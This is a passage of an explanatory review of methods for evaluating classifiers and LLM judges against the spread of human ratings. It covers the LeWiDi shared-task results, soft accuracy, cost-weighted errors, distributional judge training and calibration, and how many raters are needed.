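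The 2023 edition used cross-entropy as its main measure. The organisers dropped it because Rizzi and colleagues found in 2024 that it has several counterintuitive properties. Two such properties follow from the formula. First, even a perfect system scores worse on a dataset with more disagreement. If people split 50/50 and the system predicts exactly that, its cross-entropy is 1. If people are unanimous and the system gives their label 90%, its cross-entropy is only 0.15, although the prediction does not match the votes. Second, a single vote for a label that the system gave 0% makes the cross-entropy infinite, even if the prediction is close to the votes. If 95% of people say yes, a prediction of 100% yes is closer to the votes than 80% yes, but its cross-entropy is infinite.

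Rizzi and colleagues found Manhattan distance and the closely related Euclidean distance more suitable for questions with two answers, but warned that the measures they studied had limitations when there were more. The 2025 organisers therefore used Manhattan distance to score soft-label predictions for irony and inference. For inference, they treated each of the three labels as a separate yes-or-no question and averaged the results. They used Wasserstein distance for the two numerical scales. They scored perspectivist predictions on irony and inference by error rate, the share of individual labels that the system got wrong. On the numerical scales, they divided each error by the range of the scale, so predicting a 3 for someone who gave a 1 on the six-point scale is an error of 2 ÷ 5, or 40%.

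There were two baselines. One made random predictions, and the other always predicted the most frequent label or distribution in the training data. These are the results for the three teams that came top overall:

| Soft-label distance | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.746 | 0.422 | 1.200 | 0.449 |
| DeMeVa | 0.792 | 0.469 | 1.120 | 0.382 |
| twinhter | 0.835 | 0.447 | 0.983 | 0.233 |
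| Most frequent | 1.170 | 0.518 | 3.231 | 0.595 |
| Random | 1.543 | 0.687 | 3.350 | 0.676 |

| Perspectivist error | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 15.6% | 28.9% | 11.9% | 27.0% |
| DeMeVa | 17.2% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 22.8% |
| twinhter | 22.8% | 31.9% | 8.0% | 12.4% |
| Most frequent | 23.9% | 31.6% | 36.2% | 34.5% |
| Random | 35.2% | 49.9% | 36.7% | 49.7% |

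Opt-ICL and DeMeVa used large language models and put examples of each rater's earlier labels into the prompt. When the Opt-ICL team tested which parts of its system mattered, these examples brought large gains, while demographic details brought almost none. The twinhter team trained a much smaller BERT-based model on pairs of text and rater. All three teams first predicted each rater's label and then derived the soft labels from those predictions, which suggests that modelling individual raters helps even when only the distribution of labels matters.

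Individual raters were still hard to predict. On irony, which had 506 raters, Opt-ICL only cut the error rate from 31.6% to 28.9%, and no other team did significantly better than a baseline that always gave the most frequent answer. That baseline finished fifth in the overall perspectivist ranking, ahead of five of the nine teams, though three of those five had skipped at least one dataset and received the random baseline's score for it.

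Soft labels on irony improved more clearly. A distance of 0.422 means that Opt-ICL missed the share of people who said "ironic" by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 26 for the most frequent distribution. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable. If exactly 30% of all readers would call a reply ironic, the share among five readers chosen at random would still be 17 points away from 30% on average. (How many raters an evaluator needs is a question for later.)

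The systems did best where the same four people had rated every item, since 500 items provide a lot of evidence about each person. These raters had also written short explanations of their labels, and all three leading teams gave them to their models. If the models had explanations for the test items too, these could have nearly revealed the labels, and the scores would overstate how well the models predict people who give only a label.

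The competition also didn't test whether a system can predict a new person's ratings, because every rater in the test data had appeared in the training data. Distances aren't directly comparable between datasets either. The largest possible Wasserstein distance is 5 for sarcasm and 10 for paraphrase, so twinhter's 0.983 on paraphrase is proportionally a smaller error than Opt-ICL's 0.746 on sarcasm.

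### A hundred votes per item

Most datasets in LeWiDi have about four or five votes per item. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected a hundred votes per item for ChaosNLI, the dataset they describe in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* From SNLI and MNLI, the two inference datasets that Elangovan and colleagues used, they took items whose majority label had only three of the five original votes. They also included αNLI, in which people choose the more plausible of two explanations. According to *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), the SNLI, MNLI and αNLI parts have 1,514, 1,599 and 1,532 items, respectively.

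A three-to-two majority is weak evidence of what most people think. If 60% of all readers prefer one of two labels, a majority of five randomly chosen readers will pick the other label 32% of the time. With a hundred readers, the chance of a tie or a majority for the less popular label is below 3%. Collecting more votes can therefore help show whether people in general are divided on an item or whether the split was an accident of which five readers were chosen.

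Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, grouped items by the new votes and found that models were almost perfectly accurate on items with high human agreement, but no better than chance on those with low agreement. This made the old way of reporting accuracy look much less informative. On the closest items, a model marked wrong may have given the answer that 45 people chose and 55 rejected.

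### Testing the measures themselves

No measure of disagreement comes with proof that it is the right one, so researchers have begun to compare them. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, borrowed an idea from satellite imaging, where one patch of an image may be part land and part water. Fuzzy set theory describes such a patch as belonging to both categories to different degrees. Applied to labels, it gives a measure called soft accuracy, which for each item is

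soft accuracy = Σ min(H, M)

where min takes the smaller of the two numbers. For the comment with votes of 60/40, a prediction of 90/10 scores 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, and 40/60 scores 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. One can read these figures as the proportion of the human distribution that the system predicted correctly. When everyone agrees and the system is certain, soft accuracy is the same as ordinary accuracy.

Kurniawan and colleagues prove that soft accuracy is never higher than 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and it is often much lower. If people split 50/50 and the system predicts 20/80, soft accuracy is 0.7, while the divergence-based score is above 0.9. They think the higher score could be misleading because it looks nearly perfect. In simulations with random distributions, the correlation between the two measures was still always above 0.9. The correlation between soft accuracy and ordinary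 accuracy ranged from −0.03 to 0.73, so a system that often names the majority label may predict the split in votes poorly.

Entropy correlation, which measures whether the system is most uncertain about the items that most divide people, barely correlated with any of the other measures. Plank lists it among the main soft measures, but it doesn't reflect which label people preferred. Votes of 90/10 and a prediction of 10/90 have the same entropy, so they count as a perfect match. Entropy correlation is therefore useful only alongside a measure of the distance between votes and predictions.

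Kurniawan and colleagues found that, of the measures they compared, their soft measure correlated best with people's own preferences, although they call the correlation modest. In the version published in 2026, they more cautiously describe soft micro F1, the general form of soft accuracy, as "one of the best". This result also supports LeWiDi's choice of Manhattan distance, because for items with one label per rater, soft accuracy always equals 1 minus half the Manhattan distance, so the two measures rank systems identically. In the example, 1 − ½ × 0.6 = 0.7 and 1 − ½ × 0.4 = 0.8.

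The choice of measure sometimes makes little difference to a ranking. In *Evaluating Classification Systems Against Soft Labels with Fuzzy Precision and Recall* (2023), Harju and Mesaros applied fuzzy sets to sound classification and found that their measure ranked system outputs in the same order as KL divergence. In *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025*, Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2025) tested five models that represent individual raters on four datasets, using LeWiDi's measures and several others. Their rankings, however, shifted substantially with the measure, and no model was consistently best across the datasets even on a single measure.

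Such shifts are expected because the measures penalise different mistakes. A system that gives every label at least 5% avoids a very high cross-entropy but does slightly worse on Manhattan distance for every unanimous item. Teams can also train for the measure. In LeWiDi, a team called PromotionGo tied for first place on irony after training its system to minimise the exact distance the organisers would use. The ranking then partly reflects how well each team prepared for that measure, so a researcher should choose the measure before seeing the results and explain the choice.

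### The safety of predicting 50%

Researchers designed distance measures for items on which people disagree, but when people are closely divided, the answer is near 50%, so a system can score well by predicting 50% for everything. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, point out that such a system looks accurate on contested items "without knowing anything about them".

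An example with four comments shows how this happens. System 1 predicts 50% for every comment. System 2 correctly predicts which way raters lean, but its predictions are too extreme on the contested comments.

| People who said yes | System 1 predicts | Manhattan distance | System 2 predicts | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 1.0 | 10% | 0.2 |
| 40% | 50% | 0.2 | 25% | 0.3 |
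| 60% | 50% | 0.2 | 75% | 0.3 |
| 100% | 50% | 1.0 | 90% | 0.2 |

System 1, which has learned nothing, wins by 0.2 to 0.3 on the two contested comments. System 2 wins by 0.25 to 0.6 over all four comments. A researcher who tested only contested items, as one might with a dataset selected for disagreement, would therefore choose System 1.

Pastor and Oostdijk recommend adding measures on which a constant prediction can't score well. One is consensus separation, the average prediction for items where everyone said yes minus the average for items where everyone said no. It is 0 for System 1 and 0.8 for System 2. Another is the rank correlation between the system's uncertainty and the people's disagreement, which should be high if the system can identify contested items. They also recommend checking calibration, meaning whether items that receive a prediction of 60% get about 60% yes votes. Calibration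 alone wouldn't be enough here, because System 1 predicts 50% for all four comments and on average 50% of people said yes to them, so a calibration measure that compares only averages would give it a perfect score.

In their data, five people judged whether each of 1,482 tweets about vaccination or immigration contained an enthymeme, an argument that leaves a premise or conclusion unstated. A model trained on soft labels gave tweets that all five judged to contain one a probability barely above 50%, much the same as it gave contested tweets. They then trained a model to predict the number of yes votes out of five. For each tweet, this model estimates both which way people lean and how certain that estimate is, so it can distinguish a likely split among readers from an uncertain prediction. On 148 test tweets, the two models had almost equal macro-F1, a standard measure of label accuracy (0.671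 and 0.675). But consensus separation rose from 0.19 to 0.29, and the new model's most likely split was exactly right for 24% of tweets instead of 15%, though both models are still far from predicting disagreement well.

Corrections for overconfidence may have the same problem. Developers often use temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a number before turning them into probabilities. A larger number makes the probabilities more even. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) compared models scaled to fit majority labels with the same models scaled to fit the votes, using ChaosNLI and a set of images. Scaling to the votes improved the Brier score, Σ (H − M)², in all nine tests, by 0.079 on average for language and 0.003 for images. Dogah concludes that majority labels leave models too confident wherever people really disagree.

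This is probably right, but much of the largest gain may come from spreading probability more evenly across the labels. On the MNLI items, one small model improved from 0.302 to 0.169. If people split 60/40/0 over three labels, a system that gives each label a probability of one third scores 0.187 without reading the text, so the model's final score is not clearly better than that of a uniform prediction. Scoring a uniform prediction on the same items would settle this, and evaluators should include that comparison whenever they test on contested items.

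### Matching the votes and making the decision

A more basic objection is that a prediction closer to the human distribution can lead to a worse decision. The newspaper's editor has to either hide the comment under the article or leave it up. If the rule is to hide whatever most readers find offensive, the prediction of 90/10 leads to the right decision and 40/60 to the wrong one, although every distance measure rates 40/60 as closer. Kang and Mussmann criticize soft accuracy in general for testing whether a system's distribution matches the human one rather than whether the system decides well.

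They propose to keep counting wrong decisions but to give each one a cost that depends on how far people agreed. With two possible answers, the cost of an error on one item is

cost = |log((yes votes + 1) ÷ (no votes + 1))|

and the normalised excess cost (NEC) is the total cost of the items the system got wrong, divided by the total cost of all items. If every item had the same cost, NEC would equal the ordinary error rate.

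With ten raters, a comment that splits them six to four has a weight of |log(7 ÷ 5)| = 0.34, and a comment on which they all agree has a weight of log(11) = 2.40, about seven times as much. If a system judges one of each and gets only the divided comment wrong, its NEC is 0.34 ÷ 2.74, or 12%, compared with 88% if it gets only the unanimous one wrong, although the error rate is 50% in both cases.

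Kang and Mussmann tested this on 1.8 million online comments that people had rated for toxicity. A simple model based on word counts had an error rate of 5.3% but an NEC of 1.8%, so most of its mistakes were on comments that had divided the raters. A fine-tuned language model had a lower error rate, 4.7%, but the same NEC. By this measure, its advantage was on comments where either answer was defensible. Training models to avoid serious errors helped little or inconsistently, so for now NEC is more useful for evaluation than for training.

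Whether the objection to distance measures holds depends on the editor's decision. If the editor hides only comments that at least 70% of readers find offensive, this one should stay up. The editor would wrongly hide it based on the 90/10 prediction but correctly leave it up based on the 40/60 one. An editor who might change the threshold, or who wants to know how many readers a decision will upset, needs an accurate distribution and not just the correct majority.

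Using NEC also means assuming that disagreement makes a mistake less serious. When the votes are tied, the cost is log(1) = 0. In the Brexit dataset, a system could therefore remove or leave up every tweet that all three Muslim immigrants considered hateful and all three people in the control group did not, and its NEC would be the same.

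## Can a judge predict the spread of ratings, or one person's rating?

When raters score a summary from 1 to 5, the text is open-ended, but the scores come from a fixed set, as in classification. An evaluator can therefore treat the scores as labels and apply the distance measures from classification to an LLM judge's predictions. For Summary A, the judge would have to predict that a third of raters give a 2, a third a 4 and a third a 5. A personalised judge would have to predict that Carla gives the 2.

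### Reading the judge's own probabilities

The way to predict the spread with the least computation is to use the probabilities a judge assigns to each possible score before it writes one. Wang, Zhang and Choi, in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the mean score under these probabilities consistently predicted people's preferences better than the single most likely score did. But the probabilities usually don't match the spread of readers' ratings.

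Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out to train judges to predict the spread of ratings in *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge*, and first measured how well models do this without that training. The preprint, titled *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, reports that the KL divergence between the models' probabilities and the human ratings in SummEval ranged from 2.82 for GPT-4o to 5.23 for GPT-4o-mini. A program that gave every score a probability of 20% without reading the summary could never do worse than 1.61 (or 2.32 with logarithms to base 2). The models did worse because they tend to put nearly all the probability on one or two scores, and KL divergence penalises this heavily when people choose another.

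The result is similar with a measure that penalizes errors less harshly. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) used Jensen-Shannon distance with natural logarithms, which has a maximum of 0.83. On SummEval, the untrained model Qwen2.5-7B had a distance of 0.77 for consistency and 0.79 for fluency, while the program that always assigns 20% to each of the five ratings can't exceed 0.65.

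### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

Calibration leaves the judge unchanged and adjusts its probabilities with a formula, which the developer fits to texts that people have already rated. Temperature scaling is the simplest example. Lyu and colleagues also tested more flexible methods:

- A linear mapper looks only at the judge's most likely score and replaces it with a fixed distribution. If people gave 30% 4s and 70% 5s to the summaries that the judge scored 4, it predicts 30/70 for every such summary.
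- Dirichlet calibration calculates the new probability of each score from the judge's probabilities for all five, so it can, for example, move probability from 3 to 5.
- NAPHA, which Steindl and colleagues introduced in 2026, passes the judge's distribution through one of three small neural networks, depending on how uncertain the judge is.

The linear mapper comes from *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025), which shows that language models grading translations from 0 to 6 mostly used the top of the scale, unlike human raters. Because a bias like this affects most items in the same way, a simple formula can correct it.

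A developer also has to decide whose ratings the formula should fit. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) presents a way to calibrate the probabilities in a judge's written output to any target distribution of preferences. The newspaper could calibrate a judge to all its readers or only to members of the swimming club, and the two versions might give opposite predictions for Summary A.

### Training on the spread of ratings

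Chen and colleagues changed the judge itself by fine-tuning it, which means continuing the model's training on new examples. Their training penalty has two parts:

penalty = 0.8 × KL divergence from the human distribution + 0.2 × cross-entropy with the most common rating

The second part keeps the training stable. A handful of ratings gives only a rough estimate of what people in general think, so before each update the program slightly alters the distribution of human ratings in the way that makes the model's error largest. The model then has to do reasonably well on every distribution close to the observed one.

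| KL divergence on SummEval | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 4.94 | 3.60 |
| Training on the most common rating | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Training on the spread, without alterations | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Training on the spread, with alterations | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Training on the spread of ratings gave the best results, but training on the most common rating alone achieved at least 95% of the same improvement over the untrained models. For LLaMA3.1-8B, training on the spread helped only when combined with the alterations. The alterations may have worked partly by making the model less confident about every summary, rather than by teaching it which summaries people disagree about.

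Duplicated ratings in SummEval may also have affected Chen and colleagues' results. Lyu and colleagues found that the five crowd ratings are identical copies of one another in 807 of the 1,600 records, and used only the three expert ratings. Chen and colleagues describe the dataset as rated by both experts and crowd workers. If they pooled all eight ratings, at least five would be the same for about half of the summaries, and their models would have learned to predict agreement that never existed.

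### Changing the judge's internal state

Human-Residual Steering (HRS), which Lyu and colleagues published in October 2026, lies between calibration and fine-tuning. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and after each one its internal state is a long list of numbers. HRS edits that list once:

1. The judge processes the criterion, the article and the summary up to a chosen layer.
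2. A small added program calculates a correction from the internal state and the judge's original preferences among the five scores.
3. The program adds the correction to the internal state.
4. The remaining layers, which HRS leaves unchanged, turn the new state into new probabilities.

With h as the original state, the new one is

h′ = h + α × V × a

where V contains a few fixed directions (usually eight), a gives the amount of each direction for this summary, and α sets the overall strength. HRS learns V and a from texts with human ratings, but needs no human ratings for a new summary.

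For ordered scores, the training uses the ranked probability score. For each score from 1 to 4, it takes the predicted probability of that score or lower, subtracts 1 if the rater gave that score or lower and 0 otherwise, and squares the result. The sum of the four squares is the penalty. Suppose the judge predicts that everyone will give Summary A a 4. The penalty is 1 for Ana's 5, 0 for Ben's 4 and 2 for Carla's 2, an average of 1. A prediction of one third each on 2, 4 and 5 has penalties of 0.67, 0.33 and 1, an average of 0.67. Training on individual ratings therefore rewards the judge for predicting the spread.

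Lyu and colleagues tested HRS on 14 benchmarks from eight datasets, which also cover chatbot answers, computer code and inference. These are the Jensen-Shannon distances for Qwen2.5-7B, where lower is better:

| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Mean of all 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 0.609 | 0.772 | 0.786 | 0.590 | 0.565 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.512 | 0.622 | 0.615 | 0.500 | 0.476 |
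| Linear mapper | 0.477 | 0.214 | 0.294 | 0.404 | 0.393 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.473 | 0.209 | 0.288 | 0.401 | 0.377 |
| HRS | 0.414 | 0.159 | 0.241 | 0.383 | 0.352 |
| Fine-tuning on the spread | 0.407 | 0.179 | 0.229 | 0.379 | 0.338 |

HRS beat every calibration method on 13 of the 14 benchmarks. NAPHA averaged 0.449, or 0.396 with a different form of input. However, Lyu and colleagues had to rebuild NAPHA without the original code, and they gave it the judge's token probabilities instead of probabilities stated in words. They also rebuilt fine-tuning from Chen and colleagues' description. It did slightly better than HRS but adjusted about 88 times as many parameters.

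The ranking of methods depends on the measure, as it did in classification. In the one run that Lyu and colleagues analysed by KL divergence, Dirichlet calibration beat HRS on 8 of the 14 benchmarks. HRS requires access to the model's internal state, so a developer can't use it with a commercial judge that returns only text and probabilities. All the judges in the study were small downloadable models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

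### How much of the gain is the average pattern?

About 85% of the expert ratings for consistency and fluency are 5s, which a program could exploit without reading the summaries. If it always gave 5 a probability of 85% and 4 a probability of 15%, its distance would be 0.23 on every summary that all three experts rated 5. The untrained judge's average distance for fluency was 0.79.

Lyu and colleagues didn't include a baseline that predicts the same average distribution for every summary. The linear mapper is the closest substitute, because it can produce at most five different predictions per criterion. It got 90% or 91% of HRS's improvement on consistency, fluency and relevance, 68% on coherence, and 81% on the average of all 14 benchmarks. Most of the fall from 0.565 to 0.352 therefore required very little information about the individual text.

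HRS trained on fluency ratings predicted consistency ratings almost as well as HRS trained on consistency ratings (ranked probability scores of 0.201 and 0.199, where lower is better). Grammar and factual support differ, but both criteria have the same large share of 5s. Transfer usually worked much worse. Across seven benchmarks, HRS averaged 0.473 when trained on the same benchmark and 0.850 when trained on another. A developer would therefore need ratings of their own kind of text, though perhaps not many. With 100 rated summaries for training and others for choosing the settings, HRS cut the score for coherence from 1.095 to 0.576.

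HRS did learn something about individual summaries, especially for coherence. Lyu and colleagues correlated the mean of each predicted distribution with the experts' mean rating. A constant prediction would show no correlation. In one run, the correlation for coherence rose from 0.41 for the untrained judge to 0.67 with HRS. The gains were smaller for fluency (0.35 to 0.47), consistency (0.41 to 0.47) and relevance (0.52 to 0.56). These correlations show that HRS ranks summaries better, but not that it predicts which ones readers disagree about.

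Methods that improve a judge's predictions on average can still make some of them worse. On a dataset of chatbot answers, Lyu and colleagues looked at the quarter of items on which the untrained judge had been most accurate. The trained methods made the predictions worse on 71% to 84% of those items.

### What three ratings can't show

Three ratings per summary are a coarse target for a judge to predict. Suppose 60% of all readers would give a summary a 4 and 40% would give it a 5. Three random readers will all give the same score 28% of the time, so a summary that divides readers will often look unanimous. A judge that predicts 60/40 exactly will still have an average distance of 0.20 from the three ratings. If readers were spread evenly over all five scores, the average distance for a perfect prediction would be about 0.48. Some of the distance that remains after HRS is therefore unavoidable,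 but measuring how much would require more ratings per summary.

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, measured what a few ratings can teach a model. Kohli trained classifiers on ChaosNLI, which has a hundred votes per item, using between 3 and 100 of those votes. The table shows how much of the improvement from a hundred votes each smaller number achieved, compared with training on majority labels:

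| Votes per item | Closeness to the human distribution (KL divergence) | Knowing which items divide people (entropy correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Three votes are enough for much of the first benefit because KL divergence depends mainly on the most popular label. But they are a poor guide to disagreement, since their entropy, which measures how divided the votes are, had a correlation of only 0.44 with the entropy of all hundred votes.

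Kohli also tested a method that needs no extra votes. It mixes the same small amount of uniform probability into every majority label, so the labels contain no information about which items are contested. This reduced KL divergence from 0.226 to 0.175, compared with 0.136 for training on the real votes. More than half of the improvement came from making the model less confident about everything. The uniform mixture didn't improve entropy correlation, which stayed below 0.49, while the real votes raised it to 0.64. Kohli's items were inference questions with three possible labels, so the exact figures may not apply to summaries. Still, SummEval has only three expert ratings per summary, and average distance is the measure a judge can improve most without learning who disagrees about what.

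A predicted spread is also ambiguous. If a judge predicts that half of readers will give a 2 and half a 5, the prediction may reflect a real division, or the judge may have too little information to tell which score readers will choose. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) separates the two, and notes that existing methods for predicting distributions with a judge don't report how uncertain those predictions are. This matters to a developer deciding whether to collect more human ratings, which would supply the information the judge lacks but would only confirm a real division.

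### Predicting one person's rating

Hirota and colleagues tested personalised judges on the product ideas that their experts had scored. The ideas applied existing patents in language processing (12 experts), computer science (11) and materials chemistry (4). The experts gave 3,109 scores on six criteria, but skipped later criteria if an idea was too vague or couldn't work.

The researchers compared three kinds of judge. One received only the scoring rules. An aggregate judge also received examples scored by other experts, and a personalised judge received examples scored by the expert whose score it had to predict. The examples never concerned the same patent as the idea being scored. The judges were four Qwen3 models with 4 to 235 billion parameters, and the researchers repeated part of the test with GPT-5 mini.

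With only the rules, agreement with the experts was near zero on many criteria. Examples from other experts generally helped, and the expert's own examples helped more for most criteria and model sizes. The table shows alpha for GPT-5 mini, and for the main experiment the share of ideas in an expert's top half that the judge also put in its top half:

| | Alpha, aggregate | Alpha, personalised | Top half, aggregate | Top half, personalised |
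|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | −0.08 | 0.08 | 59% | 64% |
| Technical validity | −0.04 | −0.01 | 46% | 62% |
| Innovativeness | 0.24 | 0.23 | 68% | 56% |
| Competitive advantage | −0.03 | −0.12 | 66% | 64% |
| Need for the product | 0.19 | 0.40 | 61% | 62% |
| Market size | 0.05 | 0.26 | 49% | 67% |

Personalising probably helps partly because the judge learns how strict each expert is. In one example, both judges described an idea for customising medical records as a plausible extension of the patent, but the aggregate judge gave it a 4 for innovativeness and the personalised judge gave it a 2, as the expert had. Strictness can't explain the gains in the last two columns, because subtracting a point from every score doesn't change which ideas are in the top half. For technical validity and market size, the aggregate judge did no better than the 50% expected by chance, so the expert's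 own examples must have supplied information about that expert's priorities. On innovativeness and competitive advantage, personalising made the selection worse.

These judges received at most nine examples, so the study can't show how much more a longer history would help. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence. The researchers had 32 trained raters compare pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. Each rater judged 100 pairs per criterion and could answer "neutral", then watched a replay of their work and explained their reasons aloud. The researchers drew examples for the judges from 40 of the pairs and tested them on the other 60.

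He and colleagues found that improvement levelled off after four examples. On average, a rater's past choices raised accuracy on harmlessness from 45.2% to 48.9%, and adding the spoken explanations raised it to 50.5%. On helpfulness, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 50.1% with past choices and to 53.7% with the explanations added. Adding records of clicks and reading time usually made predictions worse. Examples from a different rater helped far less, so the judges were learning something specific to the individual rater.

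However, the personalised judges didn't beat a program that always gives the rater's own most common answer. Personalisation matters most when a rater departs from the group, which happened on 20% to 23% of pairs. On those pairs, the judges predicted the rater's answer about 36% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three answers. A few examples seem to be enough to get most of the benefit of this kind of prompt, but not enough to predict a person well.

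The judges in both studies are weaker than the best models of late 2026, and neither study used summaries. Cachola and colleagues did study scientific summaries. A description of the reader's background didn't help their judges, but those judges had no examples of the reader's past choices.

### Choosing between two summarisers

Suppose every reader gives the newspaper's first summariser a 4, while three-quarters of readers give the second a 5 and a quarter give it a 1. Both average 4.0, but a judge that predicts the spread could show the editor that the second would annoy a quarter of readers, though not why. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their judge's written explanation supports only one sampled rating, not the whole distribution.

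A predicted spread also doesn't show whether the same quarter of readers is unhappy every day. If Carla and other parents always get a summary that leaves out what they need, the editor might offer them a different one. If each day's summary annoys a different group, the summariser probably needs improving. Personalised judges could in principle tell these cases apart, if they predicted each reader's ratings well enough.

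A judge that has mainly learned the average pattern will also predict similar spreads for both summarisers, making them look more alike than they are. Lyu and colleagues tested a way to limit such errors. People rate a random 10% of the items, and the gap between their ratings and the judge's predictions is used to correct the judge's average for all the items. A poor judge then makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. On chatbot answers and code, HRS improved precision as much as collecting 38% to 39% more human ratings would have. Dirichlet calibration was equivalent to 21% to 26% more ratings. The untrained judge was equivalent to 2% more on one dataset and made the estimate much less precise on the other. The training and calibration required additional ratings. The newspaper could use this method to estimate what share of readers would give each summariser at least a 4.

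If the editor only wants to know which summariser readers prefer, a judge can predict that directly. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) converts the difference between a judge's scores for two answers into the probability that a person would prefer the answer the judge scored higher, then uses these probabilities to rank systems. The predicted and actual rates differed by about 5 percentage points on average. But the researchers fitted the formula only to comparisons in which the person had a preference, so Ben's equal ratings of Summaries A and B would have had no influence on it.

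All these methods can misrepresent readers. A developer without Carla's past ratings might instead tell the judge that she is a mother whose daughter swims. The judge would predict what it associates with such mothers, although some of them care more about the council's budget. He et al. cite evidence that descriptions of people are often too sparse or simple to predict a particular preference. Demographic details also added almost nothing to the Opt-ICL system in LeWiDi.

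A minority can also be missing from the training data. If a tenth of readers share Carla's priorities, a random group of three raters will include none of them 73% of the time. SummEval used the same three experts throughout, so if none of them had such priorities, adding more summaries wouldn't bring in that view. Distance measures can also be low when a judge ignores the minority. If 90% of readers give a summary a 4 and 10% give it a 2, a judge that predicts a 4 from everyone has a Jensen-Shannon distance of only 0.19. Personalised judges may not solve this either, because He and colleagues found that the raters who disagreed most with the group were among the hardest to predict.

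A judge that predicts ratings accurately will also predict the raters' mistakes. If most raters overlook a wrong number in a summary, a judge trained on their ratings will correctly predict 5s for consistency. A personalised judge trained on Ben's ratings will miss the errors Ben tends to miss. The editor would still need to check the number against the article.

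## What should be shown before these methods are used on free text?

An editor who wants an automatic judge to predict readers' reactions to new summaries has to test it on texts that people have already rated. Researchers have tested such methods mostly on classification, and the limitations they report suggest which tests are still missing. In the LeWiDi data used by Leonardelli and colleagues, every rater in the test set also appeared in the training set. They expect that real applications will depend on predicting the judgments of new raters. Xu and Jurgens warn that disagreement is specific to datasets and subjects, so a method may learn the quirks of one dataset.

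Neither paper prescribes an order for these tests. The order below is inferred from what an evaluator can check with each kind of data. It starts with data for which the right answer is known and moves towards the texts the newspaper cares about.

| Stage | What the evaluator knows | New test at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulated raters | The exact distribution of opinion | The method recovers the distribution, including minority views |
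| 2. Classification with many votes per item | A close estimate of the distribution | The method beats a constant guess and predicts people it has no data on |
| 3. Ratings and comparisons of generated texts | An estimate for a fixed set of texts | Rankings hold up with different raters, and the method leads to the decisions that a large group of readers would make |
| 4. Free text | How readers react to new texts | New readers of new texts confirm the predictions |

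Failing an early stage is more informative than passing it, since a pass only justifies moving on to the next stage. If a method can't recover a 70/30 split from simulated raters who never get tired or misread the question, there is little reason to expect it to do so with real ones.

### How many raters are enough?

From the second stage on, the evaluator has to estimate the distribution of opinion from a sample of people. If a share p of all readers would say yes, the share among n randomly chosen readers has a standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) of

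standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For p = 0.6, this gives:

| Raters | 3 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

With three raters, the estimate is typically off by 28 percentage points. Coming within ten points 95% of the time takes about 92 raters.

Collecting more summaries doesn't always make up for having few raters. Suppose 60% of readers would call each of many summaries relevant. Judge 1 correctly predicts 60%, and Judge 2 predicts two-thirds. With three raters per summary, the observed share can only be 0, one third, two-thirds or 1. The average gap between prediction and observation is then 0.23 for Judge 1 and 0.21 for Judge 2, so Judge 2 scores better despite being wrong. Adding summaries would make the evaluator more confident in the wrong conclusion. With a hundred raters per summary, the gaps are about 0.04 and 0.07, and Judge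 1 scores better. Squaring each gap before averaging also solves the problem, because sampling error then adds the same amount to both judges' scores.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied whether to spread a fixed number of ratings over more items or collect more ratings per item. They built a simulator that reproduces the patterns of disagreement in real classification data, such as ratings of toxic comments. They simulated one model that answered as people do and another that mixed in random noise, then looked for the smallest number of ratings with which a significance test could detect that the first was better. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item.

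The best division between items and raters depends on the measure. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a later article by two of the same researchers, explains that extra items help more with matching the majority vote, while extra raters help more with capturing the range of opinion. For numerical scores, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that extra raters often help more than extra items. In *Forest vs Tree*, though, each simulated model gave as many answers per item as there were raters, so part of the benefit of more raters must have come from measuring the models more precisely, which a developer can do without hiring anyone.

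### The same people rate many items

*Forest vs Tree* treats every rating as independent, as if a new person supplied each one. In practice, a strict rater lowers the scores of every summary they read. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by repeatedly sampling both items and raters from real datasets. In one dataset, 123 people each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. The table shows the smallest tested budget that was enough to distinguish an ideal model from one with a share of its answers randomly altered. The figure in brackets is the number of raters per conversation that gave the clearest result at that budget.

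| Measure | 30% of answers altered | 20% of answers altered |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority label | 5,000 ratings (40) | More than 50,000 |
| Average difference in the share of each label | 1,000 ratings (100) | 2,500 ratings (100) |
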